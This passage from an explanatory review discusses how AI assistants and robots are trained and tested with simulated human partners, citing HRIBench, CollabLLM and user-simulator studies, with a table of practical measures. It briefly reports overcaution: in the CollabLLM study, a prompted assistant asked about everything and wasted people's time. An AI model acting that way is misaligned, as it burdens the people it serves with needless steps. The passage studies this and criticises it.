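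*HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested robot models on 13 tasks with simulated people, whose movements a program generated from written descriptions. The best models succeeded in 53% of tasks in which the person gives a cue and 50% of those that require working together. When the person interfered, for example by reaching into the workspace, success fell to 10%. The robots still carried out the steps in the right order, but they usually continued with their original plan when they should have stopped or changed it.

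Liu and colleagues also trained a small real robot arm on three tasks, using 20 human-operated demonstrations of each. It succeeded in 3 of 30 trials. When it was first trained on simulated versions of the tasks that included people, it succeeded in 13 of 30. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the simulations also gave the arm more training data. To show that the simulated people made the difference, the study would need a comparison with the same amount of simulated training without people.

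### What the games leave out

In Overcooked, both players know that a soup is worth 20 points. The assistants and robots in these studies have no such reward, so researchers must find a substitute. In *CollabLLM*, the document had to resemble one particular article, although a real person might have been happy with a very different text. The airline and shop tasks aren't common-payoff games, because the agent must follow company rules and sometimes has to refuse what the customer wants.

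People's goals also change, and they often discover what they want by reading a draft. The simulated writer has the same target article throughout the conversation, and Suh and colleagues likewise gave each simulated user one fixed goal, taken from a recorded conversation. Neither method gives an assistant much practice with someone who changes their mind.

Most of the tasks were short. An average recording in *HABIT* lasts less than a minute, and Suh and colleagues limited conversations to five exchanges. They found that when the fine-tuned user was also the test partner, the assistant trained with it gained a larger lead over one trained with a role-playing user as conversations got longer. We would expect this pattern from the mathematics of compounding errors, but nobody has measured how it continues over weeks, when people also learn what an assistant can do and how far to trust it.

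Finally, many assistants and robots will serve more than one person. In one test of the waste-sorting robot, two people took turns beside it, and it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 close encounters. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at the same time.

Some conclusions from games therefore have direct support in these other settings, while others rest on analogy. Researchers have found by measurement that a system can score well with its training partner but less well with people, and that human data can help. It is plausible, but untested for assistants, that people will adapt to an assistant in ways its human model misses, and that repeated rounds of recording people will repair the model.

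### Practical measures

The table lists measures that developers could take now. The ratings of support are judgements based on the studies above and in earlier sections.

| Measure | Main evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Test with real people before trusting a simulated score | Suh and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues, as well as the game studies | Strong |
| Train simulated users on human–AI conversations | Suh and colleagues, with 283 people | Moderate |
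| Test with a simulated user that played no part in training | Suh and colleagues, with three of the assistants also tested by people | Moderate |
| Record robots with people present, and vary the timing | Song and colleagues, with two robot models in one laboratory | Moderate |
| Make yielding a robot's default when a person comes close | Song and colleagues, partly from early trials without a controlled comparison | Limited to moderate |
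| Monitor prediction errors and act more cautiously when they rise | The drone study by Fisac and colleagues, with recorded walkers | Limited for robots, untested for assistants |
| Collect new human data whenever the assistant changes | Theory and a simulated helicopter | Limited |

Human–AI conversations are more useful for this purpose than conversations between people because they show how people respond to an assistant's mistakes, but they go out of date. The WildChat data used to train the fine-tuned user ended in May 2024 and covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Suh and colleagues therefore tested their assistants with a second user, trained on later conversations with other models. The assistant trained with the original fine-tuned user still scored highest, with 82.8 points against 76.8 for the next best, so some of what it had learned carried over.

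To monitor prediction errors, a developer could track the probability that a fine-tuned user model assigns to each of a person's replies. If the replies become much less likely than usual, the person may be unlike those in the model's training data, or their goal may have changed. The assistant could then check what the person wants before continuing. This would apply the drone's method to conversation. However, unusual wording would also raise the error, even when the assistant had understood the request.

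Which default is safe depends on the consequences of waiting. Yielding is an easy choice for a robot arm, because drawing back takes only a few seconds and a collision could injure someone. An assistant that asks about everything wastes people's time, as the prompted model in the *CollabLLM* study did. Questions are easier to justify before an action that is hard to undo, such as cancelling a flight, than before writing a draft that the person can correct. A default also needs a limit. The robot waiting for someone to point at a container should eventually have asked for help or followed its written instruction. Developers can check such cases one at a time with unit tests like those for the kitchen.
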